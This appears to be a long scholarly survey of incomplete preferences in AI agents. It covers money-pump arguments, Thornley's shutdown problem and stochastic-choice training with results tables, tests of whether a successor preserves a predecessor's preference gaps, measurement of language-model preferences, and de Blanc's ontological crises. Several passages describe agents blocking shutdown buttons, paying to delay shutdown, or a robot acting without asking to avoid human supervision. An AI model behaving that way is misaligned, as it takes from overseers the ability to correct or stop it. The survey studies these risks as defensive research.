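The rule requires memory and foresight. An agent that has turned down an option won't later choose something it considers worse than that option, which blocks the chain from (6, 3) to (3, 6) to (5, 2). If the agent can see that (3, 6) leads to (7, 4), it won't stay at (6, 3). It may stop at (3, 6) or go on to (7, 4), since it can't rank those two. The agent therefore avoids both losses without filling the gap in its preferences.

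Thornley then argues that if an agent can foresee later trades, it can follow the Caprice Rule and has no need to fill the gaps in its preferences. If it can't foresee them, it will sometimes miss a better option, but it won't know this, so the loss gives it no reason to change. He compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

In the remaining case, the designer is far-sighted and the successor is short-sighted. Thornley accepts that the designer may gain by filling gaps here, but only if the designer has some idea of which opportunities will come up. Suppose there are two possible futures. In the first, choosing tomatoes leads to an offer of better potatoes, and choosing potatoes leads to no further offer. In the second, choosing potatoes leads to an offer of better tomatoes, and choosing tomatoes leads to no further offer. If the futures are equally likely, a successor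 that can't tell them apart has a 50% chance of missing the better version of what it chose, whether it always picks tomatoes, always picks potatoes or tosses a coin. If the first future has a probability of 60%, always picking tomatoes reduces this chance to 40%. A successor that could see ahead would reduce it to zero without having its gap filled.

Wentworth answered that general foresight isn't enough, because the Caprice Rule seems to require knowing exactly which trades will be available. When John and David are offered a swap of mushroom for anchovy, they don't know whether pepperoni will be offered later. Thornley replied that they can treat the swap as a gamble. Suppose the chance of a pepperoni offer is *r*, and they would accept it. By the utilities in the table, taking anchovy is then worth 1 + 2*r* to John, and keeping mushroom is worth 2. David prefers the gamble at any *r*.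 If *r* is above one half, both prefer to take anchovy. If *r* is below one half, they can't rank the two options together and may choose either. Wentworth still doubts that small decision trees like these are a good model of a world with many more opportunities to trade.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that an agent can have preference gaps without ever accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain if it follows a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans that its preferences make acceptable and picks any that was not strictly dominated earlier by another of these plans. Its preferences don't have to be transitive, but they must be *strongly acyclic*, meaning that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference.

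The other conditions depend on how the agent plans:

- A *naive* planner picks an acceptable plan at each step and assumes that it will stick to it. The result holds if there is no uncertainty. With uncertainty, it holds if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- A *sophisticated* planner works backwards from what it expects to choose later. For this planner the result holds even if such probabilities do depend on its plans.
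- A *resolute* planner picks a plan at the start and carries it out whatever happens, so it never follows a plan that was worse from the beginning.

These results assume that the agent knows which choices it might face. A predecessor often won't, since a more capable successor can find new options. Petersen also considers an agent that discovers unexpected choices over time, and asks whether its past choices could force it to act as if it had no gaps in its preferences. This never happens if the new choices involve only options the agent already knew about. If they involve new options, it can happen, but only to a limited extent.

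Suppose the old gardener can compare any two potato crops and any two tomato crops, but no potato crop with any tomato crop. Once she has turned down seventy meals of potatoes, she can't accept sixty, so she has to choose tomatoes over sixty meals of potatoes. But she can still choose arbitrarily between the best potatoes and the best tomatoes. In general, at least one option in each group of mutually comparable options remains permissible. Petersen proves this only for cases without chance events, and only if both preference and comparability are transitive.

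In the discussion of Petersen's result, Wentworth objects that it addresses the wrong question. An agent following the rule arbitrarily chooses a plan at the start, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. It may not have filled its preference gaps by Petersen's definition, but anyone dealing with it will see no difference. If people shut the agent down in one plan but not in the other, an agent that picked the second might actively stop them from shutting it down.

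Petersen thinks a choice doesn't reveal a preference if the agent could just as well have chosen otherwise. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it prefers hay. In a never-worse test, a tester who sees only the walk would mistake it for a preference for hay and then reject a successor that goes to the water. But Wentworth is right that once the mule is walking towards the hay, the fact that it could have chosen the water doesn't help anyone standing in its way.

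An agent may have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences, even if it can do so without loss. In a footnote to *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley grants that agents could also avoid dominated choices by completing their preferences, and asks how we can make sure that they don't. Agents usually resist changes to their preferences because the changed agent would make choices that the present one disprefers. But an agent that can't rank potatoes against tomatoes doesn't disprefer a later self that always chooses tomatoes.

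### Deliberate gaps and the shutdown problem

Thornley wants to create the kind of preference gaps that the tester has so far had to put up with. He describes the *shutdown problem* as designing an agent that pursues its goals competently but doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. He shows that complete preferences make this difficult.

An agent that makes money for its owners should prefer a long trajectory (a complete course its existence might take) in which it makes $2 to an equally long one in which it makes $1. In a third, short trajectory, people shut the agent down early. If the agent's preferences are complete and it has no preference between the short trajectory and the long $1 one, it ranks them equally. It must then prefer the long $2 trajectory to the short one, which gives it a reason to delay shutdown. If it instead ranks the short trajectory equally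 with the long $2 one, it must prefer the short trajectory to the long $1 one, which gives it a reason to hasten shutdown.

Thornley's first principle, *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), uses preference gaps to remove the problem. The agent may rank trajectories in which shutdown comes at the same time, but has a gap between any two in which it comes at different times. The old gardener can't choose between sixty meals of potatoes and forty of tomatoes, but a large enough improvement, such as a thousand meals of potatoes, would presumably settle her choice. Under POST, no amount of money makes an agent prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one.

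Real agents rarely know when shutdown will come, so they choose between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley's second principle, *Timestep Dominance*, applies to these choices. One lottery timestep-dominates another if its expected score is at least as high for every shutdown time and higher for at least one. The agent must then prefer the dominant lottery. This works like dominance over a set of utility functions, with a score for each shutdown time in place of each utility function.

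In his example, an agent can leave its button alone or block it. The table shows the total scores with their probabilities.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 (90%) | 3 (10%) | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 (10%) | 2 (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that goes by the average score blocks the button. But leaving the button alone scores one point more whether shutdown comes early or late, so an agent that satisfies Timestep Dominance leaves it alone. Thornley argues that this holds generally, because resisting shutdown always takes some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. He admits one exception, where an agent that sells lemonade might build its stand on top of the button because that happens to be the best spot for customers. The agent would then prevent shutdown without using any extra resources.

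### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train such gaps into very simple agents. They define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. (Wentworth and Lorell's committee shows its gaps differently, by keeping whatever it already has.)

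Each agent moves around a small grid and collects coins. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, but the agent can press a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An agent with an ordinary reward therefore learns to press the button. Thornley and colleagues instead group the runs into series of 64 and reduce the reward for a run length that the agent has already chosen often in the same series. The reward for a coin of value *c* is

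λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where *i* is the number of the run within the series, *N* is how many earlier runs in the series had the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length. They set λ to 0.9. Suppose the first four runs were all long. In the fifth, the multiplier is 0.9², or 0.81, for another long run and 0.9⁻², or about 1.23, for a short one. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't simply alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length equally often at random and then collect as much as possible in the time available.

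The agents are scored on neutrality and usefulness. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two lengths with equal probability. *Usefulness* is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose. After 131,072 runs, the agents with the new reward were almost perfectly neutral, and they learned to collect coins about as fast as the other agents.

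Dividing by *m* requires knowing the best possible score for each length, which nobody will know for complicated tasks. In another experiment, Thornley and colleagues left out the division and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, but a neutrality of 0.5 still means choosing one length about 89% of the time.

A follow-up by Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applies the method to four language models and to neural networks trained in gridworlds with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. The language models were trained on 2,048 prompts, most of which offer a choice of shutdown time and quality of work. One prompt offers an economic analysis scoring 5 or 3 with shutdown after 50,000 timesteps, or one scoring 9 or 7 with shutdown after 100,000. The model should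 choose at random between the analyses scoring 5 and 9 and avoid the other two.

In an update of 7 October 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported that the order of the options had partly caused some of their earlier results for language models. They reran those experiments with larger models and random option orders. The table gives the new figures and those from the 2025 gridworld. In every experiment except the gridworld, the agents faced tasks they had not seen in training.

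| Agent | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gridworld agent (2025) | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| Gridworld network, PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Gridworld network, A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
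| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.999 | 0.993 |

Choosing at random between shutdown times helps with safety only if it keeps an agent from giving up resources to change when shutdown comes. Thornley and colleagues expect that a neutral agent won't give up resources for this. A neutral agent that did would be like a person who decides something by tossing a coin, but pays to bias the coin when she could have just picked the side she wanted.

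Cullen and colleagues tested this with prompts unlike those used in training. In one, a model writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, in which case the brief would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, in which case it would score 9. The model can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the brief would then score 1 after an early shutdown or 7 after a late one. The script raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score by two points whenever shutdown comes. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the new reward lowered the share of answers that gave up points to change the odds of shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. When there was little to gain from the change, the share fell by 17 to 27 percentage points.

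So the training carries over to a new kind of choice, but the effect is modest where the incentive is larger. The models also answered multiple-choice questions about a shutdown described in a prompt, which is very different from being an agent that could actually avoid one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a neutral agent can get a perfect score for usefulness while collecting much less than an ordinary agent, because the score compares an agent only with others that chose the same run length. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run a hundred. A neutral agent collects 50.5 coins on average, and an ordinary one collects 100, yet both score perfectly. We can make the loss as large as we like by making the long run more valuable. Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to that of someone who doesn't pay her taxes because, whether or not she goes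 to jail, she would be better off keeping the money. She ignores how paying affects her chance of going to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores how pressing the button affects how long it has to work.

Cullen and colleagues accept this drawback to get an agent that doesn't resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks the evidence for catastrophic shutdown resistance is too weak to show that the tradeoff is worthwhile.

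### Whether the tests protect a deliberate gap

Suppose a predecessor AI system with these gaps can choose between an early shutdown with a score of 5 on the economic analysis and a late shutdown with a score of 9. It chooses each option half the time. Its successor has filled the gap and always chooses the late shutdown.

The successor passes the permissive test every time. If the predecessor would have chosen the late shutdown, the results are the same, and if it would have chosen the early one, the predecessor can't rank the two results. A successor that always chose the early shutdown would pass too.

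The strict test rejects the successor half the time, when the predecessor would have chosen the early shutdown. But if the tester compares single results, an exact copy of the predecessor does no better. The copy makes its own random choices, and half the time these differ from what the predecessor would have chosen. Copying guaranteed a pass on the strict test in the garden example only because the old gardener's choice of crop was fixed.

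Comparing prospects solves this. The copy passes because it offers the same even chance of each shutdown time as the predecessor. The successor that always chooses the late shutdown fails because the predecessor can't rank a guaranteed late shutdown against that even chance, at least if the predecessor's preferences satisfy Independence. The strict test can therefore reject successors that fill the gap, but the tester needs to see enough choices to estimate how often the successor makes each one.

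In the legal brief example, a successor that uses its new preference to influence shutdown writes the script, because it chooses by average score. The predecessor would rather not write it, since the brief is two points worse whenever shutdown comes. Both tests reject the script if the tester compares prospects in advance.

A permissive audit of the results is much less reliable. Suppose the script can only delay a shutdown. There is a 25% chance that shutdown comes early with or without the script, and a 35% chance that it comes late either way. In both cases the auditor finds a brief that is two points worse and rejects the successor. The audit misses the other 40% of cases, in which the script turns an early shutdown into a late one. The auditor then has to compare a late shutdown and a score of 7 with an early shutdown and a score of 3. The predecessor can't rank these, so the successor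 passes.

If the successor can avoid shutdown without giving anything up, as with the lemonade stand, even comparing prospects in advance may not help. The successor's prospect then has the same score as the predecessor's at each shutdown time and differs only in how likely each time is. The predecessor has no preference against that difference, so the permissive test accepts the successor. The strict test also accepts it if the tester treats equal scores at every shutdown time as a tie.

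We can't rely on the predecessor to preserve the gap in its preferences either. If it satisfies Timestep Dominance and foresees that a successor will waste resources on delaying shutdown, it has a reason to choose a different one. But it has no such reason to reject a successor that prefers late shutdowns and hasn't yet had to spend resources to get one. It is also unclear whose shutdown counts after a handover. Thornley measures a trajectory up to when someone presses the agent's shutdown button, and a successor might keep running after people have shut its predecessor down.

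A test that protected deliberate gaps would therefore have to examine how the successor chooses as well as what it achieves. The tester could offer it free choices between shutdown times and check that it doesn't favour one, as the neutrality measure does. She could also check that it won't give anything up to change the odds of each shutdown time, and that it leaves the shutdown button alone even when blocking it would require no sacrifice. The last check goes beyond what the predecessor's own preferences require.

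Protecting every gap in this way would be a mistake, because it would rule out a gardener with a settled taste for tomatoes, however good the tomatoes were, and the pizza contract that John and David both want to sign. The tester has to know which gaps somebody created for a reason, and the predecessor's preferences don't contain that information.

The principals who trained an AI system to be neutral about shutdown still care whether its successor resists it. If the tester uses their preferences as the standard, and applies them to how the successor chooses as well as to its results, filling the gap can count as a loss even when no result is worse. But the principals also want good work. In the economic analysis, the neutral system scores 7 on average and the successor that always chooses the late shutdown scores 9. The principals would have to decide whether to give up two points for a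 system that is less likely to resist shutdown, and they may find that they have a preference gap there themselves.

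## A predecessor whose recorded choices conflict

In the examples so far, somebody could state the old gardener's preferences, including the gaps. But a tester may have only a record of what she chose. Suppose she has moved away and left a notebook of the seeds she bought each spring. The shop's stock varied, and four entries concern leeks, beans and kale:

| Seeds in the shop | What she bought |
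|---|---|
| leeks, beans | leeks |
| beans, kale | beans |
| kale, leeks | kale |
| leeks, beans, kale | leeks |

No ranking of the three crops fits these entries, because the first three entries form a cycle. A successor now wants to change the crop, and the tester needs a standard for judging the change.

### Keeping only the unambiguous choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule for such records in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). Under this rule, x is unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. So leeks are better than beans, because she never bought beans when the shop had leeks, and beans are better than kale, because she never bought kale when it had beans. But the rule doesn't rank leeks against kale, because she bought kale when those were the only two crops and leeks when the shop also had beans.

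Suppose the plot currently grows kale. One successor switches to beans and passes the strict test. The next switches from beans to leeks and also passes. But a successor who switched directly from kale to leeks would fail, because the notebook contains no verdict on that pair. In the earlier examples, a series of strict passes implied a pass against the original baseline because the relation was transitive, which it isn't here.

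A weaker guarantee still holds, that a series of strict passes can't end at something unambiguously worse than the starting point. If it did, the verdicts would form a cycle, and each crop in the cycle would be one she never buys when a certain other crop in it is available. But on a day when the shop stocked all of them, she would have had to buy one.

This argument needs a record of a choice from the full set. Without the fourth entry, the rule returns the whole cycle, and the plot could go from kale to beans to leeks and back to kale with a strict pass each time. Most data on AI systems' preferences consist of pairwise comparisons, so this problem is realistic.

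The fourth entry also determines which verdict disappears. If she had bought beans instead of leeks that spring, kale would be unambiguously better than leeks, there would be no verdict on leeks and beans, and the second successor would then fail.

The permissive test can still let the plot decline, as it did with potatoes and tomatoes. With the original notebook, it allows a switch from leeks to kale and then from kale to beans, which are unambiguously worse than leeks.

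Another drawback is that more evidence tends to produce fewer verdicts. Suppose she prefers leeks to beans but picks up the wrong packet 2% of the time. After fifty purchases, there is a 64% chance she has bought beans at least once when she could have had leeks, and one such purchase permanently removes the verdict.

A change of wording can also make choices conflict. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment in which two groups chose between programmes against an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. Both groups were given the same figures, one as lives saved and the other as deaths, and their preferences differed predictably. If one person reversed her choice like this, the rule would not rank the programmes.

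Bernheim and Rangel allow an evaluator to set aside a choice when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood her options. That would help if the shop had mislabelled the kale. The notebook itself doesn't show whether any of the purchases was a mistake, or which one.

### The transitive core

Hiroki Nishimura's method, from *The Transitive Core* (2018), restores transitivity by keeping less of the record. It starts from pairwise choices. Here x ≽ y means that the person chooses x over y, or is willing to choose either. The core ranks x at least as high as y if, for every option *z*,

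- z ≽ x implies z ≽ y, and
- y ≽ z implies x ≽ z.

For x to rank above y in the core, any option weakly preferred to x must also be weakly preferred to y, and x must be weakly preferred to every option that y is weakly preferred to. This ranking is always transitive. If x ranks above y in the core and y above w, then any *z* with z ≽ x also has z ≽ y and therefore z ≽ w. The second condition carries over in the same way.

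Leeks don't rank above beans in the core, because she chose kale over leeks but not over beans. The other two pairs fail for similar reasons, so the core doesn't rank the three crops against each other. Suppose the notebook also shows that she always chose leeks, beans or kale over turnips. The core then ranks all three above turnips, because she never chose turnips over another crop.

| Change of crop | Unambiguous choice | Transitive core |
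|---|---|---|
| kale to beans | better | no verdict |
| beans to leeks | better | no verdict |
| kale to leeks | no verdict | no verdict |
| turnips to any of the three | better | better |

A tester who uses the core can combine strict passes again, but every change among leeks, beans and kale now fails the strict test and passes the permissive one.

The core is also sensitive to slips, and a slip on one pair can change the ranking of another. If the notebook showed that she chose turnips over kale, the core would no longer rank leeks above turnips, because turnips would now beat kale and leeks don't. This would happen even though she has never chosen turnips over leeks.

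### Experiments on people

Neither method explains why she bought the kale. She could have made a mistake, or she could have been settling a tie or a preference gap. Several experiments have tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving people an alternative to choosing.

In *Revealed Preferences under Uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl ran an experimental form of the small-improvement test. Participants chose between a bet with unknown odds and bets with known odds, and could leave the choice to chance. Some did so over a range of known odds. Suppose someone leaves the choice to chance whether the known bet offers a 35%, 40% or 45% chance of winning. She can't be indifferent every time, because she would rather have a 45% chance than a 35% chance.

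The design can distinguish gaps in someone's preferences from ties, but it can't distinguish those gaps from a taste for randomising. For example, someone who judges a bet by its worst possible odds may have complete preferences and still value a coin toss as a hedge.

In *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency*, Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) offered people real goods. One group had to choose, while the other could put off the choice at a small cost. When people in the second group did choose, their choices were generally more consistent, so some of the conflict in a record of forced choices probably arises because people had to choose. But paying to wait doesn't show that a person has a gap in her preferences, since she may be undecided and expect to find her preference in an hour. Someone with a real gap may also not pay, because she doesn't expect waiting to help.

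In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Nielsen and Rigotti asked participants to rank gambles and let them say when they couldn't. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because their payment depended on preferences estimated from these rankings. About 40% reported some incompleteness, though not often. The experimenters saw more inconsistencies when they forced people to choose. A direct report can distinguish a gap in preferences from a tie if the person understands the difference, but it will miss gaps that the person hasn't noticed.

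People are also truly indifferent between some options. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most showed at least one indifference, typically more than three. Picking two items could instead reflect a gap in someone's preferences, but a utility function with ties fitted most people's overall choices well.

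So the estimated share of people with preference gaps depends heavily on the method, and none of these methods cleanly separates gaps from everything else. The tester would learn more about the old gardener by offering her slightly better kale than by applying an average from someone else's experiment.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

A tester can ask an AI predecessor the same question hundreds of times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

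They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that a language model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time.

Mazeika and colleagues measured transitivity by the chance that a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes form a cycle. That chance fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% if the choices were made by coin toss. They measured completeness by the average confidence of the answers, and found that larger models were more decisive and more consistent across versions of the same question.

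Confidence is a weak measure of completeness. Suppose the old gardener has no exact exchange rate between vegetables and flowers, but settles every hard comparison by giving each good a weight of 0.5. Her answers will be completely confident and free of cycles, but her preferences will still have the same gaps. Mazeika and colleagues call confidence a proxy and acknowledge that decisiveness alone doesn't show whether preferences are coherent or random.

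When GPT-4o showed no clear preference between two outcomes, it often chose "A" whichever outcome the letter stood for, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better. That is good evidence that the letter tells us nothing about the outcomes. But a model with a preference gap could also default to a favourite letter, so an even split doesn't show that the model values the outcomes equally.

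Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell repeated the country comparisons with two answer scales. GPT-4o again valued lives differently by country on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but on a five-point scale that included one, it chose "No preference" for every pair of the eleven countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy came largely from how the question was asked.

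This conclusion may be premature. Mazeika and colleagues had already pointed out that a model might deny such a preference if asked outright, and a developer might well train a model to give the egalitarian answer. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities. Still, the format determines the result of a never-worse test. A successor that saves a person in one country instead of another may fail both tests under the forced answers, but it passes both under the neutral answers because the outcomes tie.

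*Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 language models to state their preferences and let them give a neutral answer, either "Equal Preference" or "Depends". They did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. "Depends" may be closer to a gap in preferences than to a tie, although it could also be a request for more information. The study excluded neutral answers because it needed complete rankings, but a tester looking for gaps would want to keep them.

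**One ordering or several.** A model's conflicting answers may come from several consistent rankings. Suppose a model picks one of these at random whenever it answers:

1. leeks, beans, kale
2. beans, kale, leeks
3. kale, leeks, beans

It will choose leeks over beans, beans over kale, and kale over leeks, each two thirds of the time. This is the cycle in the notebook, although each ranking is transitive.

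*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this idea on seven open-weight models. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which of two cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared every pair in four wordings and both orders.

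They first tested whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the answers. Under such a ranking, a model that chooses x over y 90% of the time and y over z 80% of the time should choose x over z at least 90% of the time. A rate of 60% would fail this test without producing a cycle, so the test is stricter than the one Mazeika and colleagues used. All seven models failed it on all four tasks by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. Some violations were full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

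The test assumes the same distribution of noise for every item. Mazeika and colleagues' model gives each item its own variance, so it can also produce some of these violations. But it can't produce a cycle in which the AI chooses each item over the next more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own probability. In most cases the mixture predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car. They also analysed human answers about the car. One ranking, which accounted for 59% of comparisons, tended to favour protecting children and pregnant women. Another, which accounted for 26%, tended to favour protecting doctors and executives over both groups.

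If a tester can recover such rankings, she can treat them like a utility set and require every ranking to favour the successor. With the three rankings of leeks, beans and kale, this test gives no verdict on any pair. She shouldn't simply follow the most common ranking, because a ranking's probability shows how often it produces an answer, not how much it should count.

The tester also needs to know whether a conflict reflects a gap in preferences or a factual error. When ranking cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and forty-first in the dominant one. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States. If the tester treated this conflict as a preference gap, she would protect a factual error that a better-informed successor ought to correct.

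The mixture isn't a complete explanation either. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best fit used essentially one ranking, even though the first test had rejected a single noisy ranking for those combinations too. In two others, the method estimated close to five rankings, but it was reliable only up to four in trials on artificial data. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing independent of the choices confirms that the rankings exist inside the models.

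A record without cycles may still be a poor basis for a test that measures the size of a loss, as Kosoy's Hippocratic principle does. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether a single utility function in dollars fits a model's answers both when it compares items and when it compares offers. According to the study, even a transitive ranking doesn't establish coherent dollar amounts.

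Fitted utilities may also fail to predict what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that, in 8,400 blind comparisons, models' work tied to high-utility outcomes was not reliably better than their work tied to low-utility ones. A tester who wants to know what the predecessor would have done should therefore look at its work as well as its answers.

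### How forced answers produce false verdicts

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, explain how a form without an "incomparable" option can make a rational person look error-prone. They suppose that she has two utility functions and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies from one answer to the next. If *t* is her average weight on the first function and *s* measures how steady the weight is, she chooses x over y with a probability of about

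Φ( D / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|) ), with τ = √(t(1 − t)/s)

where d₁ and d₂ are the advantages of x over y on each function, and D is the advantage at the average weight.

We can apply this to the old gardener, whose weight on vegetables has no exact value between 0.3 and 0.7. With *t* = 0.5 and *s* = 25, τ is 0.1, and the weight she uses when forced falls in that range about 95% of the time. Consider three results: (5, 5), (11, 1) and (2, 9), with vegetables first. She can't rank any two of them, but her forced answers look like this:

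- She chooses (11, 1) over (5, 5) 84% of the time.
- She chooses (2, 9) over (5, 5) 76% of the time.
- She chooses (11, 1) over (2, 9) 62% of the time.

A tester who assumes complete preferences with some noise will conclude that her weight is 0.5. The tester will then rank (11, 1) first with a score of 6, (2, 9) second with 5.5 and (5, 5) last with 5.

| Handover | Strict test, her preferences | Strict test, forced answers | Permissive test, her preferences | Permissive test, forced answers |
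|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) to (11, 1) | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| (11, 1) to (2, 9) | fails | fails | passes | fails |

Each handover gets one false verdict, as happens whenever forced answers turn a gap in the predecessor's preferences into a strict preference. If the answers favour the successor, the strict test wrongly accepts it, and if they favour the baseline, the permissive test wrongly rejects the successor. Asking more forced questions only makes the tester more certain that the weight is 0.5.

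Bernheim and Rangel's rule would do better here. If she compares (5, 5) with (11, 1) twenty times, she has about a 97% chance of choosing each at least once, and the rule then correctly gives no verdict. But it would also give no verdict if she really preferred one and chose the other a few times by mistake.

Under the formula, (6, 6) and (11, 1) both beat (5, 5) by one point at the average weight. She always chooses (6, 6) over (5, 5), because it is better on both goods, but she chooses (5, 5) over (11, 1) 16% of the time. Noise that grows with the size of the trade-off is another sign of a gap, although someone with an exact weight might also make more mistakes when a trade-off is harder.

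In the assistance game, a robot first learns from a person's choices. It can then carry out a new plan, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either accepts the plan or switches the robot off. Suppose the robot is certain that the old gardener's weight is 0.5, and its plan would change (5, 5) into (11, 1). It expects a score of 6 if it acts without asking. If it defers, it expects her to reject the plan by mistake 16% of the time, which lowers the average score to 5.84, so it acts without asking. The forced answers have given the robot a reason to avoid her supervision, even though she has made no mistake.

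Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the person answer that she would choose both options. The robot then learns several utility functions instead of one. In their demonstration with two functions, 100 choices among 60 options were enough to recover both, up to changes of scale that don't affect the choices. The robot and the person now compare results by dominance. Since (11, 1) doesn't dominate (5, 5), she keeps (5, 5), and the robot can no longer count her refusal as an error. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, no other action dominates deferring.

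Dominance alone doesn't forbid the robot from acting without asking, because in the example deferring leads to (5, 5), which doesn't dominate (11, 1) either. Benavoli and colleagues assume that an undecided robot takes no action. This assumption favors the baseline, as the strict test does, and the designer has to supply it. Reporting gaps also doesn't protect a person who actually makes mistakes. If the robot is certain of her utility functions, acting or doing nothing still dominates deferring.

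The tester must also treat a reported gap in the preferences as a gap, which a language model may fail to do. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models incomplete preferences and asked them to compare bundles of goods. In one experiment, the two models tested always answered correctly when the preferences settled the comparison. When the preferences left it open, the models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", even after the researchers rewrote the preferences in ordinary language. In another task, where models could answer freely, they added assumptions to reach a definite answer. If such a model ran the never-worse test, it could treat a recorded gap as a preference.

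## De Blanc's corridor: a goal stated in a world model that is later replaced

In the cases so far, the predecessor could describe the options, even if nobody could tell which it preferred. But if the successor discovers that the world works differently from how the predecessor pictured it, the predecessor's goal may refer to things that don't appear in the successor's model.

An agent's ontology is the model it uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls it an ontological crisis when an agent replaces the ontology in which its goal is defined. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly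 defined objects and may not appear at all. The new model predicts better, but the utility function still takes the movement of atoms as its input.

The programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal through the agent's sensor readings, which mean the same under any model. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, tries to maximise the values in a reward channel. But an agent whose goal is for a thermometer to show 20 degrees can warm the thermometer instead of the room. De Blanc wants the utility function to refer to the world outside the agent, so he looks for a systematic way to translate it from one model to another.

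### Four locations, then five

He tries this on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, numbered here from left to right. It can move one step left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so locations 2 and 3 look the same. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so location 4 has a utility of 1 and the others 0.

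The agent then learns that there are five locations. De Blanc finds it most plausible that the agent should still stand at the right end, which is now location 5. He allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stand at location 4, one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than expected. Any other answer seems counterintuitive to him.

He writes each model as a set of matrices so that he can calculate an answer. For each action *x*, the matrix T₀ˣ gives the old model's probabilities of ending up at each location, with one column for each starting location. The matrix A₀ gives the probability of each sensor reading at each location. T₁ˣ and A₁ do the same for the new model.

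He then looks for two maps between the models. The map φ takes a location in the new model and gives probabilities for its counterpart in the old one. The map φ⁻¹ goes the other way, although it need not be an exact inverse. The maps should not depend on how the locations are labelled, and if the two models differ only in their labels, the maps should match each location to its counterpart perfectly.

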